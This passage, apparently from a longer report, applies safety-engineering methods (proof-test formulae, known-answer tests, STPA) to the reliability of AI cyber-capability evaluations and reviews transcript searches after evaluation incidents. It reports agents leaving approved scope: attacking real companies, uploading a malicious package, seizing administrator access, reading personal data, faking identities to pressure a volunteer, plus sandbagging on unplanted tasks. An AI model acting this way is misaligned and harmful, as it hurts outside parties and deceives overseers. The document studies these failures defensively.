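*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), takes the formula from IEC 61508. Suppose a scorer breaks on average once in 200 days and a developer checks it every 30 days. The chance of a breakdown between two checks is about 30 in 200, or 15%. On average, the breakdown comes halfway through the interval, so the scorer is broken for about half of 15%, or 7.5%, of the time. Checking every 7 days reduces this to 1.75%.

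The approximation works when λT is small. The exact figures here are 7.1% and 1.7%. Without any checks, the scorer has about an 84% chance of being broken after a year.

To convert these shares into releases, suppose again that one model in five has the dangerous skill and a working test misses one in five of those. If the scorer always worked, 40 dangerous models in 1,000 releases would go out with ordinary safeguards. The number would be 52 if the scorer were checked every 30 days, and 43 if it were checked weekly.

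HSE restricts the formula to equipment that is rarely called upon, such as an emergency valve, because the aim is to find the failure by testing before an emergency exposes it. A scorer is used on every run. The formula still gives the right share of time failed, since using a broken scorer doesn't reveal the fault, but the scorer will produce many scores between two checks. Unlike the operator of a valve, the developer can postpone the decision until the next check. If the scorer passes, no lasting fault of the kind the check detects was present. If it fails, the developer can repair it and score the stored transcripts again.

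The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call that assumption "overly optimistic for many applications", partly because a realistic test can be impractical or even dangerous in a working plant. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2023) calls failures that an incomplete test misses "residual".

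In HSE's example, a valve has faults that occur at a total rate of 0.016 a year. With one full test every four years, it is unavailable 3.2% of the time on average. Adding a partial test every three months, which covers faults with a combined rate of 0.009 a year, reduces this to about 1.5%. More frequent partial tests cannot reduce it below 1.4%, because only the full test detects the remaining faults.

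The same thing happens to the scorer if the weekly check detects only 80% of its breakdowns and an audit every 90 days finds the rest. The breakdowns found by the check contribute 1.4% and those found by the audit contribute 4.5%, for a total of 5.9%. Checking daily instead of weekly lowers the total only to 4.7%, so the developer would do better to improve the check or audit more often.

### Known-answer tests

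Known-answer tests supply the standard that the developer lacks. For the break-in test, the developer could write a script that successfully attacks each practice network and submits the hidden file. The test should count all ten attacks as successes, and it should count an empty submission or a wrong file as a failure.

*InnoGym* (2025) describes checks of this kind on 18 scoring programs. Where tasks had known solutions, the researchers ran those solutions and compared the results with the published scores. They also submitted trivial answers, such as the same label for every item, and checked that these scored lower than the good solutions. Any program that failed a check went to review.

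Where the developer plants the case determines which parts it tests. A correct file handed straight to the scorer tests only the scorer. A scripted attack also tests the networks and the tool connection, but a script whose commands are all fixed in advance doesn't need to read the replies, so it would succeed even if the harness truncated them. To catch that fault, the developer could put a random code on the last line of a long reply and make the script use it in its next command. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, plants false claims at the very end of the list to detect a scorer that never gets that far.

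Tests for the absence of bad behaviour need particular care, since a broken test also finds nothing. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes a check that an agent's software can't leak a file from outside its workspace. The software passes if the file's contents never reach the model, but it would also pass if its reading tool didn't work at all. A "positive control" therefore performs the same read on material that should reach the model. If that material doesn't arrive, every test that depends on the control counts as failed.

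One planted case may not be enough. If the scorer rejects three in ten correct solutions at random, a single correct case passes 70% of the time. Ten independent cases would all pass only about 3% of the time (0.7^10).

The λT/2 formula helps decide how often to run the test, but many faults come from software changes. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the task environment, the scorer, the harness or the scoring rule changes. A practical schedule would be a check after every such change, and before and after each batch of runs.

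A failed check should count as no result. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tested an automatic scorer against human labels. Of the responses that people had agreed were positive, the scorer caught none of the two from one model and one of the three from another. Five responses are too few to measure its accuracy well, but the researchers had required evidence that the scorer worked, and without it they left two hypotheses unresolved. In the break-in example, a developer who did the same would apply the strict safeguards.

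The check itself may be faulty. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing privacy attacks, the researchers removed a required positive control and confirmed that the code would not report a pass without it. They also changed text that only the scorer should see and confirmed that the attack's predictions stayed the same.

### What a planted case cannot reveal

Known-answer tests find the kinds of fault their writers had in mind. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) reports that three earlier versions of its harness passed all their own checks (15 of 15, 41 of 41 and 62 of 62) while containing nine defects between them. AI-assisted reviews found all nine. The researchers then rebuilt the defects in 16 deliberately broken versions, and three of these went undetected until someone wrote checks aimed at them. Even the current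 suite of 64 checks missed three reworded hints that gave away the answer.

A correct result on a planted case also doesn't prove that the score separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The scripted attack breaks into each network, which shows that the tasks are possible, but they may still be too hard for any current model, even a dangerous one. To rule that out, the developer would need a model already known to have the dangerous skill. No such model exists if no model has yet shown the skill, although human testers of known ability could help set the difficulty.

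A script also can't reveal how a model chooses to behave. If a developer mixes easy planted tasks with the real ones to see whether the model is trying, a model that recognises the planted tasks could solve those and hold back on the others. The harness and scorer would pass every check, but the score would still not measure the model's skill. AI scorers may recognise planted cases too. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, the false claims carried labels beginning with "SEED". A program that only matches text patterns would ignore these labels, but a language model can take them as a sign that the claims are fake. Planted cases should therefore look like real ones, including in their labels.

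### Random faults and design errors

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware methods such as FMEA don't suit AI. These methods assume that components fail at random and at rates engineers can measure, as when radiation damages a circuit. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf adds that a focus on parts misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole, and regards FMEA as useful only inside a broader analysis.

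Much of this applies to evaluations. Most faults that auditors found in well-known benchmarks were design errors, such as a hidden test that requires a function name the task never mentions. That test was wrong from the first run, so it has no meaningful λ. For design errors, the quality of the check matters far more than its frequency, because a check that can't detect the error will miss it however often it runs. The λT/2 formula suits faults that appear over time, such as a dead link, an expired password or an automatic update that changes a file format.

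The criticism is less damaging to the lists themselves. "Rejects every correct submission" is a useful entry whether the cause is a worn-out disk or a programmer's mistake, and writing it down requires no failure rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an FMEA for AI that covers timeouts and changed interfaces alongside organisational causes. It also names incomplete classification of incidents as a condition that affects whether people detect technical failures. Reviewers found the nine defects in the validation harness by examining the design after the tests had passed. Those reviews were not formal FMEAs, so they support examining designs more than any one method of doing so.

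Khlaaf's point about whole systems is harder to answer. In one of the faults Nguyen described, the agent software wrote the model's reasoning to one data field and the server read it from another. Each program worked as intended, so a list of broken parts might include neither. A HAZOP has a better chance of finding the fault, because applying the guide word "no" to the transfer between them gives "no reasoning arrives". But it too examines one transfer at a time, and it might not raise the question of why the developer still trusts a score after the harness has changed. STPA was designed for such questions about control and feedback.

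### A taxonomy from first principles

Another way to look for hazards that nobody has reported is to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. This method, common in nuclear power and aerospace, estimates how likely accidents are and how severe they would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that the classical form assumes engineers can broadly identify in advance how a system could fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to make up for this limitation with a taxonomy derived from what any AI system needs to perceive, process and act on its surroundings.

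The taxonomy has four top-level categories: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings through which it acts) and the domains where harm occurs. Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. An assessor takes one aspect at a time, such as knowledge of cybersecurity, and imagines it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. They also consider harm the system could cause by doing dangerous tasks well or useful ones badly, and look for aspects that are more dangerous in combination.

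Unlike an incident-derived taxonomy, this method can identify a hazard that has never caused an event. Wisakanto and colleagues explicitly reject the assumption that risks will be obvious when they appear and that people can fix them afterwards. The upper three levels don't depend on incident reports. At the two lowest levels, the entries are only examples, and assessors add their own, partly from repositories of known risks and incidents.

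The taxonomy still has no obvious place for a broken scorer. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* publishes the upper three levels in full, and none of the entries concerns evaluation or measurement. The nearest is "Release Process", one of six aspects under operational affordances. An assessor could record a release based on an empty score there, but the heading doesn't suggest it. The distinction between harm from competence and harm from incompetence doesn't help either, because both categories describe the model, and a broken scorer can hide either one.

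Evaluation results enter the framework as evidence for its estimates, so an empty score could lower the estimated risk of a dangerous model. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a failed assumption can invalidate a whole safety assessment, and they want assessors to document their assumptions. An assessor who writes down "the scorer works" may then ask what evidence supports it. An FMEA of the test harness would prompt that question even if nobody had written the assumption down, because the scorer is on its list of parts.

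## Analysing control and feedback: STPA applied to an evaluation

A HAZOP team that studies the break-in test one transfer at a time may find a lost reply, but it can easily stop before reaching the point where the developer believes the score. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst instead begins by deciding which losses to prevent and which decisions could lead to them, then works out what could cause a careful person to decide wrongly.

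STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on something and monitors the result. A loss can occur even when every part works as designed, because the controller's model of what it controls can be wrong.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals, which engineers expected but which weren't in the software requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

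Two controllers can be wrong at once. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind that its switches did not register weight on the wheels, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

In STPA's terms, the controller in such a loop takes control actions and receives feedback. Its process model is its representation of the thing it controls, and its control algorithm is the rule it uses to decide. In the break-in test, the developer's control algorithm is to apply strict safeguards at 20 or more successes in 100 runs. Its process model is what it believes about the model's skill, and its feedback is the score.

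Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, chose STPA for AI partly because an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. They also point out that AI can be either the controller in a loop or the thing people control. They wrote prompts that help an analyst look for causes in each part of a loop, including the sensors, the decision rule and the delays. Their work covers one simple kind of loop during operation, so it does not extend to a pre-release test with several controllers in a chain.

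### Losses and hazards

In the first step, the people with a stake in the system agree on the losses to prevent. The break-in test needs two:

- L1: Criminals use the released model to attack a network, and people come to harm.
- L2: Honest customers can't use a harmless model.

Each hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to one of these losses:

- H1: The model is on release with weaker safeguards than its skill requires (L1).
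- H2: The model is on release with stricter safeguards than its skill requires (L2).

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, none of which names a component. A broken scorer therefore enters the analysis later, as one possible cause of H1 or H2. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. The constraint for H1 is that the safeguards must be at least as strong as the model's skill requires.

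Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, arrived at almost the same hazard. They studied a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of their eight hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. They derive three constraints from it:

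- Safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times.
- If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.
- If losses have occurred, the system must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the harm. The model stays off until the safeguards have proved adequate for the capability it has shown.

The hazardous state depends on the model's actual capability, so a developer who matches safeguards to the measured capability can still be in that state if the measurement is wrong. The second constraint is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a developer usually relies on the evaluation to detect a mismatch. If the evaluation is flawed, the developer needs another source of information about the model.

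### The control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The diagram for the break-in test has four levels, shown here as a table from highest authority to lowest.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The evaluation team and the terms of release | Orders the test; applies strict safeguards | The evaluation team's report |
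| Evaluation team | The harness | Starts the runs; accepts the result | Score, error messages, transcripts |
| Harness | The model's run | Sends the task; passes on commands; ends the run | The model's commands and submission |
| Model | The practice network | Sends commands | Replies that the harness returns |

The scorer acts as a sensor in the feedback path between the harness and the evaluation team. The developer is four levels above the practice network and does not observe it directly, so its understanding of the model's skill depends on every feedback path below it.

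### Unsafe control actions

No control action is unsafe in itself. In the third step, the analyst looks for situations in which each action would lead to a hazard, using four standard types. With eight control actions in the table above, the analyst has 32 combinations to consider. Here are the eight for two of the actions:

| Type | Developer applies strict safeguards | Evaluation team accepts the result |
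|---|---|---|
| Controller doesn't take the action | The model can break into networks, and the developer leaves it with ordinary safeguards | The team rejects a sound high score, so the developer never acts on it |
| Controller takes the action | The model is harmless | Most of the model's commands never reached the network |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Criminals have already been using the model for weeks | Nobody has looked at a transcript yet |
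| Stops too soon or continues too long | The developer lifts the safeguards after a later test gives a false low score | The team still relies on the result after the harness has changed |

A study of single transfers might miss the question in the bottom right entry, which is also easy to overlook in STPA. Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions, but none of the fourth type, perhaps because most of their control actions are brief, such as shutting down an agent. Safeguards and trust in a test result both last for months, so the fourth type deserves more attention in an evaluation.

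### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Carlucci and colleagues work through four kinds of explanation. Applied to a developer that releases a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards, they give:

1. The feedback is right, but the controller decides badly. The team reports 25 successes, and the developer, under pressure to release, ignores its own threshold.
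2. The feedback is wrong, late or missing. The team reports 4 successes for a model that can do much better.
3. The controller decides well, but the decision never takes effect. The developer orders strict safeguards, and an old setting leaves the model open to everyone.
4. The decision takes effect, but the system doesn't respond as expected. A vetted customer sells its access to criminals.

Uninformative tests belong to the second kind. Suppose an engineer wrote the harness for an earlier model, which sent its commands one line at a time. The harness ignores anything longer and returns an empty reply. The new model tends to send short programs of several lines, so most of its tool calls fail.

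The model would also get an empty reply from a command that ran and printed nothing. It tries other approaches until its budget runs out. The harness records a finished run without a correct file, and the scorer correctly counts it as a failure. Four runs succeed, on networks where one-line commands are enough.

The evaluation team sees 100 finished runs, no error messages and a score typical of a weak model, so it accepts the result. The developer compares the score of 4 with its threshold of 20, concludes that the model lacks the skill, and approves ordinary safeguards.

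Nobody in this chain sees an event to report, because no run crashes and nobody breaks a rule. The harness handles one-line commands as its author intended, the scorer judges correctly, and the developer follows its own threshold. The system still enters H1 on the day of the release and stays there until somebody tests the model in another way or attacks a network with it.

A HAZOP team could find the first link by asking what happens if no command arrives. An STPA analyst also has to explain why the evaluation team and the developer would both accept the result. Carlucci and colleagues used another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in work combine, to find a similar problem. When a company upgrades its model, its behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model.

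### From the scenario to a check

The scenario leads to a more specific constraint: the developer must not relax safeguards in response to a low score unless it has evidence that the model's commands reached the network in those runs.

To check this, the team can compare the commands the model wrote, which are in the transcripts, with the commands that arrived, which the practice networks can log. If the model wrote 3,000 commands and the networks logged 900, the team reports that it has no result, and the developer keeps the strict safeguards. The count of arrivals has to come from the networks because the harness might count a command as sent before dropping it.

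This check needs no past incident and no estimate of how often a harness loses commands. It also works when every model scores zero. But it covers only one scenario. If the commands arrive and the harness cuts off the replies, the two counts still match, so the team needs to compare the replies separately. A model that deliberately underperforms would pass both comparisons.

Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. Here, if the developer discovers after the release that commands went missing, it must apply strict safeguards until it has repeated the test.

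### Earlier uses on AI systems

In an earlier study, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems to see how well its steps applied to AI. The systems were a Dutch early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did the analyses, drawing on published work, regular meetings with developers and, for the image generators, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The co-authors reviewed the analyses.

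They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different stages of development and use. They found that STPA's main concepts applied with a few adaptations, such as a broader list of losses that included privacy and creativity as well as injury.

Some of the findings concern measurement. In the sepsis project, the team preparing the data could choose clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The system is meant to raise the alarm before a doctor suspects anything, so a model trained on those variables could do well in tests but be of little use on the ward. The system was still being designed, so no accident could have revealed the problem.

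A missing feedback loop between teams was common across the three cases. Model developers often used data that another group had collected earlier, with no channel back to that group. The engineer who wrote the harness for one-line commands could likewise have no contact with the new model's developers.

Rismani and colleagues studied how to apply STPA to AI and what an analyst gains from it. Their cases show that STPA can identify specific, plausible hazards in AI systems, but do not test whether another method would have found fewer.

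Carlucci and colleagues looked for missing feedback with a related method, STECA. They compiled one description of a typical developer's controls from safety frameworks, other company documents and the law, then checked each of its 21 control loops for gaps. They list feedback as "absent" in the loop where executives decide whether to authorise or restrict a model's capability level and deployment.

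This finding covers only the published record, as they stress, and companies may have channels they haven't described publicly. Still, a blank in that entry gives an auditor reason to ask what information the executives receive and how anyone would know if it was wrong.

### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, often involving software or interactions without a failure. They add that it took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause.

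They wrote the handbook to teach the method, and they support the claim by citing presentations at STPA workshops. They also argue on theoretical grounds that an STPA can include everything an older analysis would produce, because STPA's model of accidents includes chains of failures as a special case. But a particular team may still miss a cause that the method allows for.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a larger evaluation, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA in workshops and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with safety problems that neither group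 had known about and that had emerged when the systems were in use.

According to Thomas and Van Houdt, participants found real flaws that the standard assessments had missed. On each survey question, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed. All participants said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about automation and human behaviour. Most thought it would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, though some of them had missed part of the discussion of that case.

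Withholding the known problems was a good feature of the design because it kept participants from working backwards from them. The results are less informative because they consist mainly of survey answers from people who had just taken the training. A count of what each method found and missed would have been better evidence. If the organisers chose systems because standard methods had missed something in them, the comparison also favoured STPA from the start. The benchmark included only problems that had already appeared in use, so neither method could get credit for finding a hazard that had not yet appeared.

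The evaluators were also insiders. The first author, John P. Thomas, apparently co-wrote the handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors.

An appendix contains more persuasive evidence. In 2014, Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already been through standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis identified a single cause that could have led to a catastrophic failure, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators approved similar systems on other aircraft without STPA. Twice afterwards, such a system shut down both engines in operation, in the way the analysis had predicted. The changes made to procedures and software after the second shutdown matched those the analysis had recommended years before.

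For some time, the condition appeared in a hazard analysis but not in any accident report. A prediction made before an event is much stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards. But the account of how well the prediction matched comes from Thomas's 2023 workshop talk and concerns one type of system.

The appendix lists dozens of other applications, most from the same series of workshops. Embraer, for example, analysed an aircraft's smoke control system with STPA and standard methods in parallel, and STPA revealed additional accident scenarios. People who got little from STPA had less reason to give a talk about it, so the list can't show how often it was of little use.

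This is good evidence that STPA can find hazards that standard aviation methods miss. There is weaker support for the claims that it finds everything they find, and at lower cost. For AI evaluations, the comparison is still mostly theoretical. Carlucci and colleagues, for instance, decided against FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components, and against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined process steps with a clear design intent and no adversary. They didn't try either method on the same system.

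### Complete on paper

Reviewers can use STPA's grid of controllers, actions and types of unsafe action to check that an analyst has skipped no combination, but a full grid does not prove that the analysis is complete.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA, then had the tool analyse itself. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates a grid with one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. They call this "completeness by construction", since the model can't skip a combination.

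The guarantee covers only the actions that the model has put in the control structure. With the same tool description and settings, GPT-4o produced 48 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. Each control action has four slots, so Claude must have listed at least 62 control actions, while GPT-4o could have reached its total with 12. Both models filled every slot for the actions they listed. No one measured how many of the 248 were useful, because no human experts had scored the same analyses.

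A slot can be filled without being analysed. In a trial on conventional systems, eight responses from the model DeepSeek V3 ended early, and the tool marked those slots as not applicable. It kept a record of these cases so that a person could find them, but a count of filled slots would have included them.

The analysis also depends on the description of the system. When Tetteh and colleagues shortened the description to 66 words, it no longer mentioned that the tool compares the answers of several models, and the analysis no longer identified any hazards from that comparison. An analyst who works from an incomplete diagram can miss hazards in the same way.

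The control structure for the break-in test has such a gap because it leaves out whoever maintains the practice networks. An analyst could therefore fill all 32 slots without thinking of the update that removes a network's flaw. The FMEA included that fault because the task file was on its list of parts.

In a real example, Carlucci and colleagues include a hazard about mismatched safeguards, the same hazard that a broken evaluation can cause. But their control structure consists of a safety oversight team, a software engineer, the AI agent and the company's code. It has no evaluation team, and none of its seven control actions is a choice of safeguards for a release. Their table of unsafe actions would not lead an analyst to the lost commands, even though it looks complete because every action is linked to a hazard. They kept the model simple on purpose and describe the results as exploratory.

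The two kinds of completeness combine as follows:

share of hazards found = share that arise from the loops in the diagram × share of those that the analyst finds

Suppose 75% of the hazards arise from loops in the diagram and the analyst finds 80% of those, though nobody knows either number for a real system. The analysis then finds 60% of all the hazards. More careful work on the grid can raise the 80%, but without a better diagram the analysis can't find more than 75% of the hazards.

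Records from outside the analysis can help test the diagram. For example, the harness's version history lists everyone who has changed its code, and the access settings list everyone who could. Any person or program on those lists but not in the diagram may be a missing controller.

### Judgement, volume and missing probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and so identify different hazards. They reply that this is true of qualitative methods in general, and that STPA at least leaves a record others can inspect. A reviewer who sees that the diagram has no evaluation team can object to the omission. That is an advantage over an unexplained list, though it helps only if the reviewer knows what is missing.

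Thomas and Van Houdt put more weight on expertise. They write that a team typically needs a facilitator with years of experience on large STPA projects, and that success is limited without one. The advice is reasonable, but it makes the method harder to test, because its supporters can blame a poor result on the team. If two qualified teams analysed the same evaluation separately, comparing their results would show how much the findings depend on the analyst.

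The output can also be too long to use. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios from their 22 unsafe control actions. They found these far too detailed, so they had a second instance of the model group them into general types. Their table lists 35 of these types, including feedback that accurately measures the wrong thing. That type would cover many uninformative tests, but an engineer reading only that description would not know to look for commands longer than one line. A team can keep the general types for an overview and the detailed scenarios for the loops that matter most.

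STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team with time for only five checks can't choose them from its results alone. Carlucci and colleagues leave their hazards unranked because estimates from public documents would look more precise than they are. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. This requires no failure rates, so it avoids the problem that FMEA's occurrence ratings have with silent faults. A team could also rank a scenario higher if nothing in normal operation would reveal it.

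Carlucci and colleagues expect developers to do the ranking themselves, using internal data such as incident histories. A developer who relied mainly on those histories would put the lost commands at the bottom of the list, since they have never caused an incident.

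## Searching evaluation runs in which nothing was reported

Even if lost commands never cause an incident, they leave a visible pattern in the transcripts, where one command after another is followed by an empty reply. Evaluations produce a great deal of non-event data, records of operation in which nobody reported an incident. A developer can search these records for latent conditions, but what it finds depends on how it chooses which runs to read.

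### The records an evaluation leaves

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as systematically tracking and analyzing an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark. Different records can reveal different conditions.

| Record | Conditions it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of failed runs | Cut-off replies, missing software, refusals scored as wrong answers |
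| Transcripts of passed runs | Leaked answers, lucky guesses, scorers that accept empty work |
| Blocked attempts | An agent's tendency to leave its approved scope while the barrier holds |
| Aborted and timed-out runs | Broken stop commands, limits that are too tight, crashes counted as failures |
| Configuration records | Open internet access, the wrong model version, a harness update halfway through a test |
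| Task audits | Infeasible tasks, missing instructions, tests that reject correct work |

An evaluation run may be recorded as a failure when the model never tried the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 6,390 transcripts by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer.

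Runs that passed need reading too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) analysed the logs of an agent from the official code of TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found only after the evaluation had finished that the examples supplied to the agent included actual benchmark tasks.

Blocked attempts can be informative even when no violation occurs. Bouke describes a study of 840 runs that compared low and maximal reasoning effort and found no unauthorised tool calls at either setting, but the agents probed the rules more often at maximal effort in every condition. In another study with a strict permissions policy, 33% of 2,051 trials contained a blocked action, and agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or gave a wrong solution.

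A task audit doesn't require any runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. The figure covers training environments and combines several faults, so it doesn't estimate how many evaluations are faulty. But Anthropic found the faults three months before it knew of any break-in by its models.

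Transcripts can help such an audit find more flaws. In one test that Mohl and colleagues cite, an automated auditor found 83.3% of the known flaws in a scientific benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them.

### Anthropic's searches

Until July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which a model had reached the internet.

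Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July. It covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it.
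- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application.

An outside partner had built the test environments for all six runs. A misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the search, all six runs might have remained in the records as ordinary attempts at a hard task.

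Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It was from January; the earliest of the other three was from April. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

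By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this second search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", so there may be milder cases.

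The four incidents amounted to a known-answer test, which the search passed. The test was easy because Anthropic designed the search knowing what those incidents looked like. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

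Anthropic had good reason to look for break-ins first, but these searches could not measure how common broken scorers or infeasible tasks were. Neither fault puts a public address in a transcript, so in Anthropic's larger search most affected runs would have been among the 98% that nobody examined further. Even if one in ten of the 481 million transcripts had come from a run with a broken scorer, the published result would have been the same.

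Anthropic separately searched recent internal evaluations for misconfigured test environments as well as for escapes. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a compromise of an outside system. Incident reports leave out conditions like these, and Anthropic found them because it searched for them directly.

### The stop command that failed

In the fourth incident, a broken command kept an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from aborting an impossible task. The model had made the task impossible by accidentally giving its target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's.

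After the abort failed, the model looked for other ways to reach the target, then found an open route to the internet and a machine belonging to a third party. It took this machine to be part of the exercise, used a password from a file to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

Because the stop command was broken, a reviewer who looked only at how the run ended would conclude that the model had chosen to continue to the last token, but the transcript contains eight attempts to quit. Bouke therefore separates the chance that an agent tries to stop at a given step from the chance that it stops. These chances are equal only if the harness carries out every stop command.

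If the harness carries out none of the attempts to stop, the second probability is zero for every model. A test that recorded only completed stops would then give a cautious model and a reckless one the same result, so it could not measure their willingness to stop.

The eight attempts don't show that this model was careful in general. Anthropic found that the model never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack the other systems.

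### Why 3 in 141,006 is not a failure rate

The three incidents in 141,006 runs do not provide an estimate of how often AI evaluations go wrong, whether we count the incidents (one in 47,000) or the six runs separately (about one in 23,500).

The 141,006 runs are those in which a model could have obtained internet access, and it is unclear how many had an open connection. Six bad runs would be 0.6% of the runs with an open connection if there were 1,000 of them, and 6% if there were only 100. Adding 141,000 runs from properly sealed environments would halve the overall rate without making any test safer.

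The runs were not independent either. Four of the six involved the same model attempting the same challenge, and all six took place in the same partner's environments. A developer with a different partner might have no such runs, or many more. The fourth incident can't simply be added to the count, because it came from the set of transcripts that the first search missed, and Anthropic hasn't given the size of that set.

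The count includes only one kind of failure, unauthorised access to real systems, so a run with a truncated reply or a faulty scorer counts as a run without a failure.

### AISI's review of 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers far fewer runs but describes a more complete review. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute had been testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access deliberately enabled. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 actions outside the approved scope across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

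| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The overall rate of 8% doesn't represent any of these rows well. Even the 21% for Mythos 5 isn't a stable rate, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

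In "a number of runs" of this test, a misconfigured prompt made the task look impossible. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but adds that some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

Four numbers would help to separate these explanations: how many runs had the faulty prompt, how many did not, and how many in each group contained an action outside the scope. The 10 incident runs alone are not enough to calculate them. AISI had the data to count all four because it also reviewed the 112 runs in which nothing had gone wrong, but its public summary doesn't include the breakdown.

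AISI is now auditing past evaluations for "comparable behaviour", so it is again searching by outcome. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. These checks can find faulty tasks regardless of what the agents did.

### Sampling by condition

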